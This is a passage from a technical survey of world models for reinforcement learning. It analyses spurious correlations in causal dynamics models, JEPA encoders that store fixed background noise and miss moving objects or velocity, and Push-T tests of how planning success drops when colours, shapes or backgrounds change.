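The penalised model also did badly in the manipulation environment, even though it has a mask. The mask is a set of trainable parameters, and training adds the same penalty for each input the mask lets through. An input is kept if, on average over the data, it improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

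This works poorly when some events are common and others are rare. For example, using a marker might improve the training predictions by 0.002 at every step because of a chance pattern. Using the green cube's position might improve them by 1, but only in the one step out of a thousand in which the cube blocks the hand, so its average benefit would be 0.001. A penalty of 0.0015 would then keep the marker and drop the cube. A penalty below 0.001 would keep both, and one above 0.002 would drop both, so no penalty would keep only the cube.

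Wang and colleagues found that the penalised model used spurious inputs to predict frequent events, such as the markers' movements, and left out real but rare influences, such as the fixed cube blocking the hand. Only 84% of the arrows in its learned graph were real, and the graph included 46% of all real arrows. Better tuning would probably not have fixed these errors, since the researchers had already searched for the penalty that gave the most accurate graph.

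The conditional mutual information test also averages over the data, so it too misses rare influences. Its main advantage is avoiding false arrows. Evaluating the ratio on held-out data probably helps, because a chance pattern in the training data usually won't improve predictions there.

### Keys, food and a crowing rooster

Studying a learned correlation requires training data that contain one. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, used a small grid world in which an agent collects food, which restores its health, and keys, which open chests. Health falls at every step, and the episode ends when it reaches zero. If the agent gathers food and keys on the same rounds, holding a key will correlate with better health in the log, although the food is the cause. A model fitted to this log may then use the number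 of keys to predict health.

Their method tests a suspicious arrow by changing what the agent does. If the model has a positive weight from keys to health, the researchers train the agent to have as many keys and as little health as possible. The agent can hold keys while it starves, so the new log contains many steps where it has both keys and poor health. The researchers add these data to the old log and refit the model. Unlike the test at unseen positions, this one uses only states that the agent can reach by acting in the environment.

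Volodin and colleagues also work out when a model will prefer a spurious variable to a better one. They illustrate this informally with the task of predicting sunrise. A rooster's crow predicts sunrise perfectly in places with roosters but fails elsewhere, while a measurement of the Sun's position works everywhere but is noisy. If the data come almost entirely from places with roosters, relying on the crow gives the lower error.

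In the formal version, an episode reaches the place without roosters with probability $q$, and the measurement fails with probability $p$. Write $f_1$ for the measurement, which is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and $f_2$ for the crow, which is 1 only where there are roosters. The outcome to predict is 1 in both places. Fitting $\hat{y} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$ by least squares gives

$$w_1 = \frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - (1-p)\,w_1.$$

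If reaching the second place takes ten correct choices between two actions, an agent acting at random gets there about once in a thousand episodes. With $p = 0.05$, the weight on the measurement, $w_1$, is then only 0.02, and the weight on the crow, $w_2$, is 0.98. If the agent reached the second place in half of the episodes, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.10. Without noise in the measurement, $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 0 as long as the agent gets there in at least one episode.

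So noise in the training data can make a model rely on a spurious variable, by making the true cause less useful than that variable. Adding noise to the crow at test time would reveal this reliance. It would also raise the error of the model with weights 0.02 and 0.98 far more than the error of the other model, so the test distinguishes the two models without extreme values.

Volodin and colleagues define the best causal graph as the one with the smallest error under the worst possible behaviour policy:

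$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G).$$

Here $L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error of graph $G$ on data from policy $\pi$. This definition ranks the noisy measurement above the crow, because the measurement's error is the same everywhere, while there is always some policy under which the crow predicts badly. Nobody can try every policy, so the researchers use a finite sequence of them.

Wang and colleagues had a similar aim when they collected data in the manipulation environment. They rewarded their agent for reaching states in which the dense prediction was better than the masked one, since this suggests that the mask leaves out a real cause. The resulting graphs were 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.1% for a random policy and 88.9% for one that sought large prediction errors. The error-seeking policy kept moving the red cube, whose motion is hard to predict, and neglected the other two.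 A difference of one percentage point corresponds to five or six arrows, but with three models per policy it is modest evidence.

### Disturbing more variables

The shift in a model's prediction depends on how many nuisance variables the researcher changes, as well as on how far each one moves. For a linear model this is easy to write down. Suppose the model has $d$ inputs, a share $\rho$ of them are nuisance variables, and none of these has a weight larger than $w$ in size. If each nuisance variable moves by at most $\Delta$, then

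$$|\hat{y}_{\text{after}} - \hat{y}_{\text{before}}| \le \rho\, d\, w\, \Delta.$$

Halving the share of nuisance inputs lowers this limit as much as halving the weights or the shift. A correct mask makes it zero. The formula gives the worst case, in which all the shifts push the prediction in the same direction.

In *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) kept the ten coloured objects but left out the positions. They disturbed the objects' colours instead, and varied how many they disturbed. Their environment has a full causal graph except when the first object, the root, is red. In the full-fork version, a red root is the only object that affects the others, so the other objects' colours don't matter for predicting one another. Hwang and colleagues call such variables "locally spurious"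 because they are real causes in other situations.

At test time, the root was red and the models received noisy observations of two, four or six objects. The researchers scored only predictions for the objects without noise. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Familiar states | 2 noisy objects | 4 noisy objects | 6 noisy objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense network | 88.3 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 32.4 |
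| A dense network per variable | 89.2 | 26.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' masked model | 89.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Mask from the true overall graph | 89.6 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Separate mask for each sample | 90.1 | 41.6 | 37.5 | 42.3 |
| Hwang and colleagues' model | 89.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 49.1 |

The model with the true overall graph loses more than half of its accuracy when two objects are noisy. Its mask is correct, but the mask has to let those objects through because they matter whenever the root isn't red, and it doesn't block them when the root is red. A large loss in this test therefore doesn't show that a model has learned false arrows.

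Dividing a dense model into a separate network for each variable didn't help either. The separate networks can still use every input, and in this test they did worse than the single dense network. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024), however, credits modular models, which use independent sub-modules, with better generalisation.

Hwang and colleagues' own model has 16 learned reference vectors, each with its own mask. An encoder turns the state and action into a vector, and the model selects the mask of the nearest reference vector. It predicts the next state using only the inputs that this mask leaves open. Training improves the masks, reference vectors and predictions together, and penalizes leaving inputs open.

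The encoder also receives the noisy objects, so noise could lead it to the wrong mask. The researchers checked for this in a version with four reference vectors. The encoder mapped all the familiar states with a red root to the same reference vector, whose mask matched the true graph for that situation, and it mapped most of the noisy states to that vector too. The model that infers a separate mask for each sample was less reliable. In a second environment, its masks changed between familiar and unfamiliar states even though the true graph was the same for both.

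Comparisons within a column of the table are safer than comparisons across columns. Familiar states include roots of every colour, whereas the noisy tests use only red ones, so the first drop in accuracy could be partly due to the change in situation. A test with a red root and no noise would separate this effect from that of the noise. Accuracies for different numbers of noisy objects aren't strictly comparable either, because the researchers score eight objects in one case and four in another. This may be why several models seem to improve as the noise spreads. With two noisy objects, Hwang and colleagues' model has a clear lead, although its accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With six, its lead over the true-graph model is only about seven points.

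Performance fell in the same way when a planner used the models to match the colours to a target. With two noisy objects, the average reward fell from 19.0 to 6.5 for the dense network, from 19.6 to 7.8 for the true-graph model, and from 19.3 to 15.3 for Hwang and colleagues' model.

The second environment applies the same idea to a robot arm, a ball and a box. The ball and box attract each other magnetically if both are red, but if one is black, the box has no effect on the ball. At test time one object was black and the box stood in an unfamiliar place, and the robot had to predict the ball's path to reach it. Rewards fell from about 8.4 during training to 0.9 for the dense network and 1.0 for the true-graph model. Hwang and colleagues' model reached 4.8 on average, again with large differences between runs.

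### Hiding inputs and training again

All of these tests change the inputs to a trained model. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained new models with some inputs hidden. The models predicted the position of a simulated humanoid's left knee over three and five steps. One model received every input. Another lacked the positions and velocities of the left shoulder and elbow, which seemed unrelated to the knee, and a third lacked those of the left hip and the knee itself.

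Hiding the shoulder and elbow lowered the error on test data, while hiding the hip and knee gave the highest error of the three models. (The caption of the error plot calls the second model by the third's name, but the text and appendix both report this result.) Tomar and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations interfered with the model that received everything.

The result shows that the extra inputs made learning harder but, as with the gauge, retraining can't measure how much the first model relied on them. The researchers also used their own judgement to choose which inputs to hide. A swinging arm moves the trunk and can slightly affect the knee, so the shoulder may not be a true nuisance variable. A model could still predict better without it if the effect is too small to learn from the available data.

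A smaller example from the same paper shows how much extra data an unnecessary input can require. It has three variables, each with 21 possible values, and each variable's next value depends only on its own current value and the action. To predict one variable, a learner that estimates probabilities by counting and treats every combination of the three as a separate case has 9,261 cases to learn for each action, compared with 21 for a learner that ignores the other two variables. With few samples, the first learner's estimates varied with the policy that collected the data, while the second's quickly settled near the true value. The first learner also can't estimate probabilities for a combination it has never seen. These problems can occur even when the variables are uncorrelated.

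More data should therefore reduce the problem on familiar states. Tomar and colleagues tested this on the humanoid by comparing a standard model with one whose training encouraged it to ignore inputs that didn't help consistently. The second model performed clearly better with 200,000 to 500,000 samples, but the two converged as the data grew.

Tomar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a mask can harm planning. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest difference in the predicted probabilities for variable $i$ between two states that the mask treats as the same, and let $\varepsilon_R$ be the corresponding difference in reward. The error in the estimated value of the best plan is at most

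$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} \sum_i \varepsilon_i\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each $\varepsilon_i$ is multiplied by $45\sqrt{C}\,R_{\max}$, so hiding a real cause can be costly. An open nuisance input adds nothing to the sum, because the bound doesn't include the errors of a network trained on limited data. The constant $C$ limits how much more often any policy can visit a state and action than they occur in the data. The bound therefore covers only states that some policy can reach, which excludes a marker that a researcher has moved off the table.

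## Fixed and changing noise in images

The simulators in the previous section gave each model a list of variables. A model that works from camera images also has an encoder, and training determines what information the encoder keeps. A nuisance variable can therefore do harm in a second way, by filling the latent state and displacing information needed for prediction. Whether this happens depends on what the model learns to predict and on how long the nuisance variable stays the same.

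### Predicting pixels and predicting encodings

A reconstruction model predicts the next image. Its decoder turns the predicted latent state into pixels, and training reduces the squared difference between those pixels and the real next image.

A joint-embedding predictive model, usually called a JEPA, has no decoder. It encodes the real next image as well as the current one, and training brings the predicted latent state close to the next image's encoding. Because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, it could make prediction perfect by returning the same numbers for every image, but the model would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse and add loss terms to prevent it.

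Images contain a lot of detail that nobody can predict or needs to, such as the flicker of leaves. Joint embedding is attractive because a JEPA can leave this detail out of its encoding, whereas a reconstruction model's error includes all of it. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin et al., 2024) describes the common motivation as a preference for abstract features.

### A moving dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this idea on videos of a blurred dot moving inside a square. Each video has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels and 16 actions, which specify how far the dot moves between frames. The researchers generated a million training videos and added a background of either uniform noise, which is a random brightness at every pixel, or a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

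The noise was either changing, with a new background in every frame, or fixed, with one background for a whole film and a different one for the next. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the brightness of the brightest noise pixel relative to the brightest pixel of the dot.

After training, the researchers froze the encoder and the predictor. They encoded only the first frame of a film, ran the predictor through the 16 actions, and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from each of the 17 states. A linear probe is a single layer of weights, so it can recover only information that is fairly accessible in the state. They trained the probe on 300,000 films and tested it on 10,000 others.

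Every method located the dot well with changing noise, but both JEPAs tested failed with fixed noise, whether the background was random or photographic. Reconstruction performed well with both fixed and changing noise up to $\alpha = 1.5$.

These results came after a search over 100 settings for each noise type and level. When the researchers kept the settings that worked best on clean films, the JEPAs still worked with changing noise but failed at dimmer levels of fixed noise. Reconstruction now failed with changing uniform noise, so its earlier success depended on tuning, which is harder when nobody knows the true position of the relevant object.

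A second experiment replaced the noise with extra dots. The action controls one dot, another moves at random, and a third stays still within each film but changes position between films. The errors are in units of the square's side.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA, SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
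| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guess the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Both JEPAs, one using VICReg to prevent collapse and the other SimCLR, located the stationary dot best, so a distractor can dominate the learned state without covering the image. With VICReg, the state held less accessible information about the controlled dot than an untrained network's did. SimCLR did better, but its error was the same for the controlled dot as for the random one. A probe could achieve roughly that error from each dot's starting position alone.

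The inverse-dynamics model learns to infer the action from the encodings of two consecutive frames. It did very well in all the noise experiments, but here it ignored the stationary dot, which provides no information about the action.

### How copying the noise brings the loss to zero

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by describing a solution that satisfies all three terms of VICReg's loss but contains no information about the dot. Suppose the background noise is normally distributed and fixed within each film. The encoder copies $D$ of the noise values into the latent state $s$, so each entry of $s$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The predictor ignores the action and returns its input.

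The prediction term compares the predicted state with the next encoding. Since the noise is the same in both frames,

$$\|f(g(o_t), a_t) - g(o_{t+1})\|^2 = \|s - s\|^2 = 0,$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $f$ the predictor and $o_t$ the image.

The variance term is there to rule out collapse. For each entry $j$ of the state, it penalises a standard deviation below a target $\gamma$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_j) + \epsilon}\right),$$

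where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance here is across the films in a training batch, at one time step. Every film has its own background, so the standard deviation is $\sigma$, and the term is zero once $\sigma$ is at least $\gamma$. An encoder can ensure this by scaling up the values it copies. Nothing in this term requires the state to change during a film.

The covariance term penalises entries that vary together, which stops the encoder from storing one number $D$ times. Noise values at different pixels are independent, so storing them also makes this term zero, apart from sampling error in a finite batch. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so an encoder would have to combine their values before storing them, but photographs caused the same failure in the experiments.

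The state in these experiments had 512 entries and each image had 784 pixels, so noise alone could fill the state. SimCLR has an equivalent solution. With unlimited comparison films, its loss is lowest when each prediction matches its target and the encodings spread evenly over a sphere. Normal noise copied from the images and rescaled to a fixed length meets both conditions.

Changing noise removes this solution. If the encoder copies noise that is new in every frame, the best prediction is the noise's average, and the expected squared error is $D\sigma^2$. The encoder can't avoid this error by shrinking the values, because the variance term keeps $\sigma$ near $\gamma$ or above. With 512 entries and $\gamma = 1$, the error is at least 512 if the variance term stays at zero. The dot's position can be predicted without error, because the next position follows from the current one and the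 action.

But the dot is just as predictable when the noise is fixed. An encoder that kept the dot along with some of the noise could also reach zero loss, so the derivation shows only that training may produce an encoder that discards the dot. Keeping only the noise is probably easier to learn, because the predictor can then copy its input instead of learning how actions move the dot.

The same reasoning explains why reconstruction behaved differently. With uniform noise at $\alpha = 1.5$, each noise pixel has a variance of about 0.19, while the dot's squared brightness adds up to about 6. Storing the dot's two coordinates therefore removes far more error than storing two pixels of noise. Changing noise leaves an unavoidable error of about 147 per frame. A missing dot adds little to that error, which may be why reconstruction needed tuning with changing noise.

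### Noise during training and noise at test time

Like the tests on objects and markers, the moving-dot experiment changes something that has no effect on the outcome, in this case the dot's position. In those tests, the researcher disturbed a trained model, but Sobal and colleagues trained a new model for every kind and level of noise, so they measured what training leads a model to store.

The probe checks whether the latent state contains the cause at all, rather than checking stability. A model could pass the probe and still depend on the background, because the latent state may encode both the cause and the background.

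The background and the dot's position were independent in the training data, so the failure isn't a spurious correlation by the causal definition, although Sobal and colleagues call it one. The background predicts only itself, and those predictions are correct. The failure arises because a JEPA can reduce its loss by changing what it predicts, which a model with fixed prediction targets cannot do.

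Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the moving-dot experiment with a control that shows fixed noise doesn't hide the dot better than changing noise. They trained the same kind of encoder directly on the dot's true position, and it did equally well with both. The encoder receives one frame at a time, and a single frame looks the same with either kind of noise. The difference between fixed and changing noise in the moving-dot experiment must therefore come from the training objective.

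### Backgrounds that drift

Real backgrounds are rarely either new in each frame or perfectly still. Gulati and Nemenman covered the range between with noise that keeps a fraction $\kappa$ of its previous deviation from the average and makes up the rest with fresh randomness. The best one-step prediction of a copied noise value leaves an error of $(1 - \kappa^2)\sigma^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ for changing noise ($\kappa = 0$) and 0 for fixed noise ($\kappa = 1$). At $\kappa = 0.9$, the noise takes about ten frames to lose most of its correlation with its starting value, but the error is already down to $0.19\sigma^2$, so a slowly changing background can also be attractive to encode.

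In experiments, the ordinary SimCLR model failed as the noise's correlation time approached the length of the film. A different model, trained on real footage of a swinging pendulum, failed in the same way. With fixed noise, its latent states formed one cluster per film instead of a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Using more films or longer ones didn't help.

SimCLR trains a model to pick out the correct next encoding from encodings of other films. The model can do this from the background alone, because each film has a different one. To prevent this, Gulati and Nemenman drew the wrong answers from other moments in the same film, so that all the candidates share a background and only the moving parts distinguish them. This reduced the error under fixed noise to about that of a model trained directly on the true position. The method still performed poorly when the noise stayed correlated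 for about as long as the film lasted, and it needs films in which the system moves through much of its range.

### The ball and the scoreboard

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in a current model without adding any noise. The model, LeWorldModel (LeWM), is a JEPA that prevents collapse by pushing the states in a batch toward a normal distribution. They trained it on Pong, which has two bats, a fast ball and a score that seldom changes. They used a six-layer probe so that it could also detect information stored in a complicated form. A probe that always guesses the average has an error of 1.

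LeWM's error was 0.003 for the score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. An encoder with random weights had an error of 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information about the ball that was there at the start. The latent state had room for this information, since it had 192 entries and six numbers describe the scene.

Tuning helped more here than the moving-dot results suggested it would. A search over settings reduced LeWM's error for the ball to 0.163. Tuning helped much less in two games with more moving parts. In one of them, the probe's error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1, but the training loss didn't indicate a problem.

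To measure the effect on planning, the researchers also gave four simulated control tasks a wood-grain background, cropped differently for each run, and trained every model on these images. Over short plans, LeWM reached the goal in 20.4% of attempts on average, and in 4.0% when it had to push a T-shaped block into place. Extending its anti-collapse term across time as well as across films, which addresses the gap in the variance term described above, raised the average to 41.7%. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised it to 77.2%.

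During training, MotionJEPA uses an extra encoder that receives the difference between consecutive images, in which a fixed background cancels out. The model has to predict this encoder's output from the two latent states. MotionJEPA averaged 81.8%, and 86.4% when combined with inverse dynamics. In Pong, it recovered the ball, the bats and the score almost perfectly.

Inverse dynamics alone has the limitation shown by the three-dot experiment. In Pong, it kept the bats, which the player controls, but lost the ball. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports the same problem for features that matter to the task but that the actions neither affect nor reveal. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, so that the uncontrollable part can hold the distractors. It didn't collapse in any configuration tested, while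 LeWM failed even with the smallest number of distractors.

### Is slowness the right explanation?

Sobal and colleagues summarised their finding as a preference for slow features, which change little from one frame to the next. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) object that features should be judged together rather than separately. For example, a traffic light may change unpredictably, but its current colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off.

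They prove that, under idealised conditions, a JEPA keeps the set of features $S$ whose current values carry the most information about that same set's next values:

$$\max_S \; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

Here $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values at time $t$, and the competing sets must all fill the latent state equally. Fixed noise scores very well on this measure, while changing noise scores badly unless it helps predict something else in the set. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting other features.

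This limits what we can conclude from the changing-noise result. Sobal and colleagues drew each background independently of everything else, so keeping it could not help a JEPA predict anything else. A warning lamp that flickers before a machine moves is just as unpredictable, but a JEPA may well keep it because it helps predict the movement.

The preference for slow features can also be useful. Sobal and colleagues suggested a hierarchy of models working at different time scales, and Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built one in *H-JEPA*. When a simulated four-legged robot moved through a maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but not its rapid leg movements. Planning with three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. But the background never changed in these simulations. For real robot videos, where the scene and lighting differ between episodes, the researchers added an inverse-dynamics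 loss.

### What a single frame leaves out

In the moving-dot films, every image showed the dot's position, but training discarded it. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a different problem, whether the encodings of current JEPAs contain velocity at all. They add no noise and start with a short proof.

Without motion blur, an image depends only on the scene's configuration $q$, such as a pendulum's angle. An encoder that receives one image at a time must therefore return a function $h(q)$. A pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions, and both passes produce the same encoding, so no probe can tell the directions apart, however large the encoder. With no other information, the best predictor can only average over the possible velocities.

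The researchers tested the released LeWM models for four tasks without retraining them. Linear probes recovered position with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.94 to 0.98. For velocity, $R^2$ was between −0.005 and 0, no better than guessing the average. A position probe like the one in the moving-dot experiment would not have detected this failure to recover velocity.

The probes also failed when they received the encodings of three consecutive frames. The proof doesn't explain this failure, because velocity can be estimated from three positions. The movement between frames may have been too small relative to the error in each encoding. When the researchers trained their own models on the block-pushing images, probes given three frames encoded by an ordinary JEPA predicted the block's velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.10 and the agent's with an $R^2$ of 0.04.

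A second test starts two simulations from the same configuration with opposite velocities and checks whether the model's predictions separate as the simulations do. For the released block-pushing model, the predicted separation was less than 1% of the true separation. But the researchers had turned off the simulator's damping for this test, and the model had trained in a world where moving objects stop almost at once. Predicting little coasting was correct in that world, so the result reflects the change in physics more than the encoder.

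They also report a separation of exactly zero in six experiments with a predictor that receives only the current frame. The separation had to be zero because the two starting images are identical, so the predictor gives the same output for both.

The proposed model, TI-JEPA, predicts both a pose code, computed from one frame, and a motion code, computed from the differences between recent pose codes. The motion network has no constant term, so a frozen scene always gives a motion code of zero. In tasks that required stopping at a goal, TI-JEPA finished 55% closer to the goal than the single-frame predictor on a pendulum and 64% closer on a cart balancing a pole.

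LeWM's predictor receives three frames, so a baseline that also receives three frames gives a fairer estimate of the benefit for existing models. The numbers are average final distances from the goal when the planner could correct its course.

| Task | Three-frame baseline | TI-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Free-moving ball | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| Pendulum | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Cart and pole | 0.240 | 0.175 |

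TI-JEPA did better only on the cart and pole. On the block-pushing task with its usual physics, neither kind of model could plan successfully. Both moved the block 1 to 4 pixels, while an expert moved it about 120.

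## Changing colours, shapes, backgrounds and sensors

Sobal and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of background in the moving-dot experiment. With an already trained model, researchers can instead change one property of a simulated scene, such as an object's colour, size or mass, and count how often a planner using the model still reaches its goal. Researchers call a property they can set independently a factor of variation.

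These tests don't change the model's weights, and neither did the tests that moved objects and markers to unseen positions. The position tests scored the dynamics predictor's output, but a planning test records only whether the robot reached the goal. By then the change has affected the encoder, the predictor and the planner, so a failure could have started in any of them.

### The Push-T test

The *stable-worldmodel* software from Maes and colleagues has three main parts. A "World" runs the simulator, a "Policy" chooses the actions, and a "Solver" uses a world model's predictions to search for good action sequences. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can alter the World without changing the trained model or the planner.

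Each built-in environment lists its factors by name, and a researcher can fix a factor at a chosen value, draw its value at random, or vary all the factors together. The simulator applies the values when an episode starts and keeps them until the episode ends, so a failure reflects a lasting change in the scene rather than flicker between frames. Researchers can't edit the contents of some simulators, such as those for Atari games, so the software uses filters to add noise to the finished image, blur it, shift it or cover parts of it.

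The main experiments use Push-T, in which a blue disc, the agent, pushes a grey T-shaped block around a white canvas. The planner receives images of the current scene and the goal. Both come from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, so the goal is always reachable. The planner has 50 steps to reach it. The canvas also shows a green T, called the anchor, which plays no role in the task because the goal image sets the target.

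Maes and colleagues compared LeWM with two other world models. PLDM is also a JEPA, trained with several terms against collapse and an inverse-dynamics loss. DINO-WM trains only a predictor, which works on patch features from DINOv2, an existing image encoder trained on a large collection of images. All three learned from the same expert recordings. When starts and goals came from expert trajectories, LeWM reached the goal in 94% of attempts, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%.

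### From expert data to a single changed factor

The researchers then gradually moved the starts and goals away from the training data. They took them first from the expert's training trajectories, then from expert trajectories held out of training, then from trajectories of a random policy, and finally from random trajectories with every factor varied at once.

Switching from expert to random trajectories leaves the scene's appearance unchanged but puts the disc and block in arrangements that an expert rarely produces. Success fell to 50.8% for LeWM and PLDM and to 20% for DINO-WM. DINO-WM's loss of 72 percentage points is larger than any further loss that a change of colour or shape could cause, because only 20 points remained.

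This matters for reading the single-factor results, which also use random trajectories. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Changed factor | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
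| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Anchor angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

The apparent effect of a change depends heavily on the baseline. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, February 2026) tested only DINO-WM and listed the same 13 single-factor values as the May paper, but compared them with the model's 94% success rate on expert data. Against that baseline, a new agent colour lowers success by 76 points, to 18%. Against the 20% that the May paper reports for unchanged random trajectories, it lowers success by two points, or one attempt in 50. The February paper also reports 12% success on random trajectories, and against that figure the new colour would seem to help.

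These differences are small, and so are the samples. The single-factor values are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attempts each, while 50.8% matches 130 successes in 256 attempts. With 50 attempts, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%.

LeWM and PLDM started with higher success rates, but nearly every change cut them by at least half. Changes to the anchor give the clearest sign of unnecessary dependence, since the anchor affects neither the physics nor the goal. Oddly, PLDM was unaffected by a new agent shape, which changes how the disc and block touch, but a new agent colour, which changes nothing physical, reduced its success rate to 8%.

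The result for rotating the agent is hard to explain. The agent is a disc, so turning it should change neither the image nor the physics, unless the simulator marks its orientation. Success should have stayed near 50.8%, but it fell to 14% for LeWM and 22% for PLDM, far too much to be chance. Something else may have differed between the baseline and these runs. PLDM's 52% success with a new agent shape suggests that any such difference didn't affect every run, but we still shouldn't draw strong conclusions from differences between individual rows.

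Maes and colleagues measured LeWM's success with background colours from around the colour wheel. Success stayed high near the original white and toward green, but collapsed as the background became more strongly red, blue or purple. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between background and objects, and that it still works on green backgrounds because the anchor is green. This graded response is good evidence that the background matters, though a blue background might also make the blue disc hard to see.

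### Prediction error and planning success

Maes and colleagues tested whether measuring prediction error could replace running the planner for LeWM and PLDM. They recorded the prediction error on 256 trajectories in each of the four stages and compared the errors for successful and failed plans. The errors grew from stage to stage, but within each stage the errors for successes and failures overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that prediction error correlates poorly with planning success, and suggest that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, cause most failures.

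The first conclusion holds within a stage. Across stages, those with larger errors also had more failures, so the data don't rule out that errors cause failures. They do show that the average error on a trajectory poorly predicts whether that plan will fail.

This can happen because a planner needs the model to rank action sequences correctly, which is different from predicting each outcome accurately. Suppose two sequences would leave the block 2 cm and 5 cm from the goal. If one model predicts 12 cm and 15 cm, its squared error is 100 for each, but the planner still picks the right sequence. With another model that predicts 4 cm and 3 cm, the squared error is only 4 for each, but the planner picks the wrong one.

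The planner also uses the model to predict the outcomes of many actions that are not in the recorded data. In these experiments it sampled 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per plan, and kept those with the best predicted outcomes. If the predicted outcome of one unusual sequence is far too good, the search will tend to find that sequence, even though the model's error on recorded trajectories stays low. Maes and colleagues think something similar happened with TD-MPC2, a model that usually learns by trial and error in the environment. Trained only on the expert recordings, it succeeded in 12% of attempts, and its plans quickly drifted into states unlike those in the data.

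In 2020, Lambert and colleagues altered a dynamics model so that the return from using it for control fell, while the likelihood it gave to validation data stayed largely the same. A model can therefore become much worse for planning with little change in validation likelihood, the standard check.

The right measure depends on the question. To test directly whether a model uses the background, a researcher can compare its predictions for two images with the same physical state and different backgrounds, as Resani and Shi did with their context twins. An operator who wants to know whether the robot will still do its job needs the success rate, but that can't show which component failed. It also ignores how far each attempt ended from the target. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) counts a Push-T attempt as successful if the disc and block end up within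 20 pixels of their targets and the block is within about 20 degrees of the right angle, so a plan that misses by 21 pixels scores the same as one that never touches the block.

Success rates can also mislead when a test is too easy to pass. In OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm has to move a cube, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that a random policy succeeds 48% of the time because the test checks only where the cube ends up. A model that scores 50% there is barely better than a random policy.

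Nazirjonov and colleagues studied another stand-in for planning success. Their model divides an image into "slots", each meant to describe one object, and a standard score measures how cleanly the slots separate the objects. During the encoder's training, this score and Push-T success rose together, with a correlation of 0.96. The relationship flattened early in OGBench-Cube, where the large, easily separated arm dominates the score but success depends on the small cube. Prediction error averaged over an image has the same weakness when the relevant object is small.

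### Changing an object or the whole scene

Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their slot model with DINO-WM and LeWM by changing one factor at a time. The slot model groups features from a frozen, pretrained encoder into object slots and predicts how each slot will change. DINO-WM predicts similar features patch by patch. LeWM trains its own encoder and summarises the whole image in one vector.

When individual objects in Push-T were given new colours, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, especially LeWM. LeWM's result makes sense if its single vector has to describe the entire image, because a new background then changes the predictor's whole input. Slots give some protection because a new disc colour should mainly affect the disc's slot.

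Maes and colleagues also found that DINO-WM copes better with a recoloured object than with a recoloured background, although their scores for it were very low. Its baseline success rate was only 20%. With new colours for the disc, block and anchor, it scored 18%, 18% and 20%, while a new background halved its success rate.

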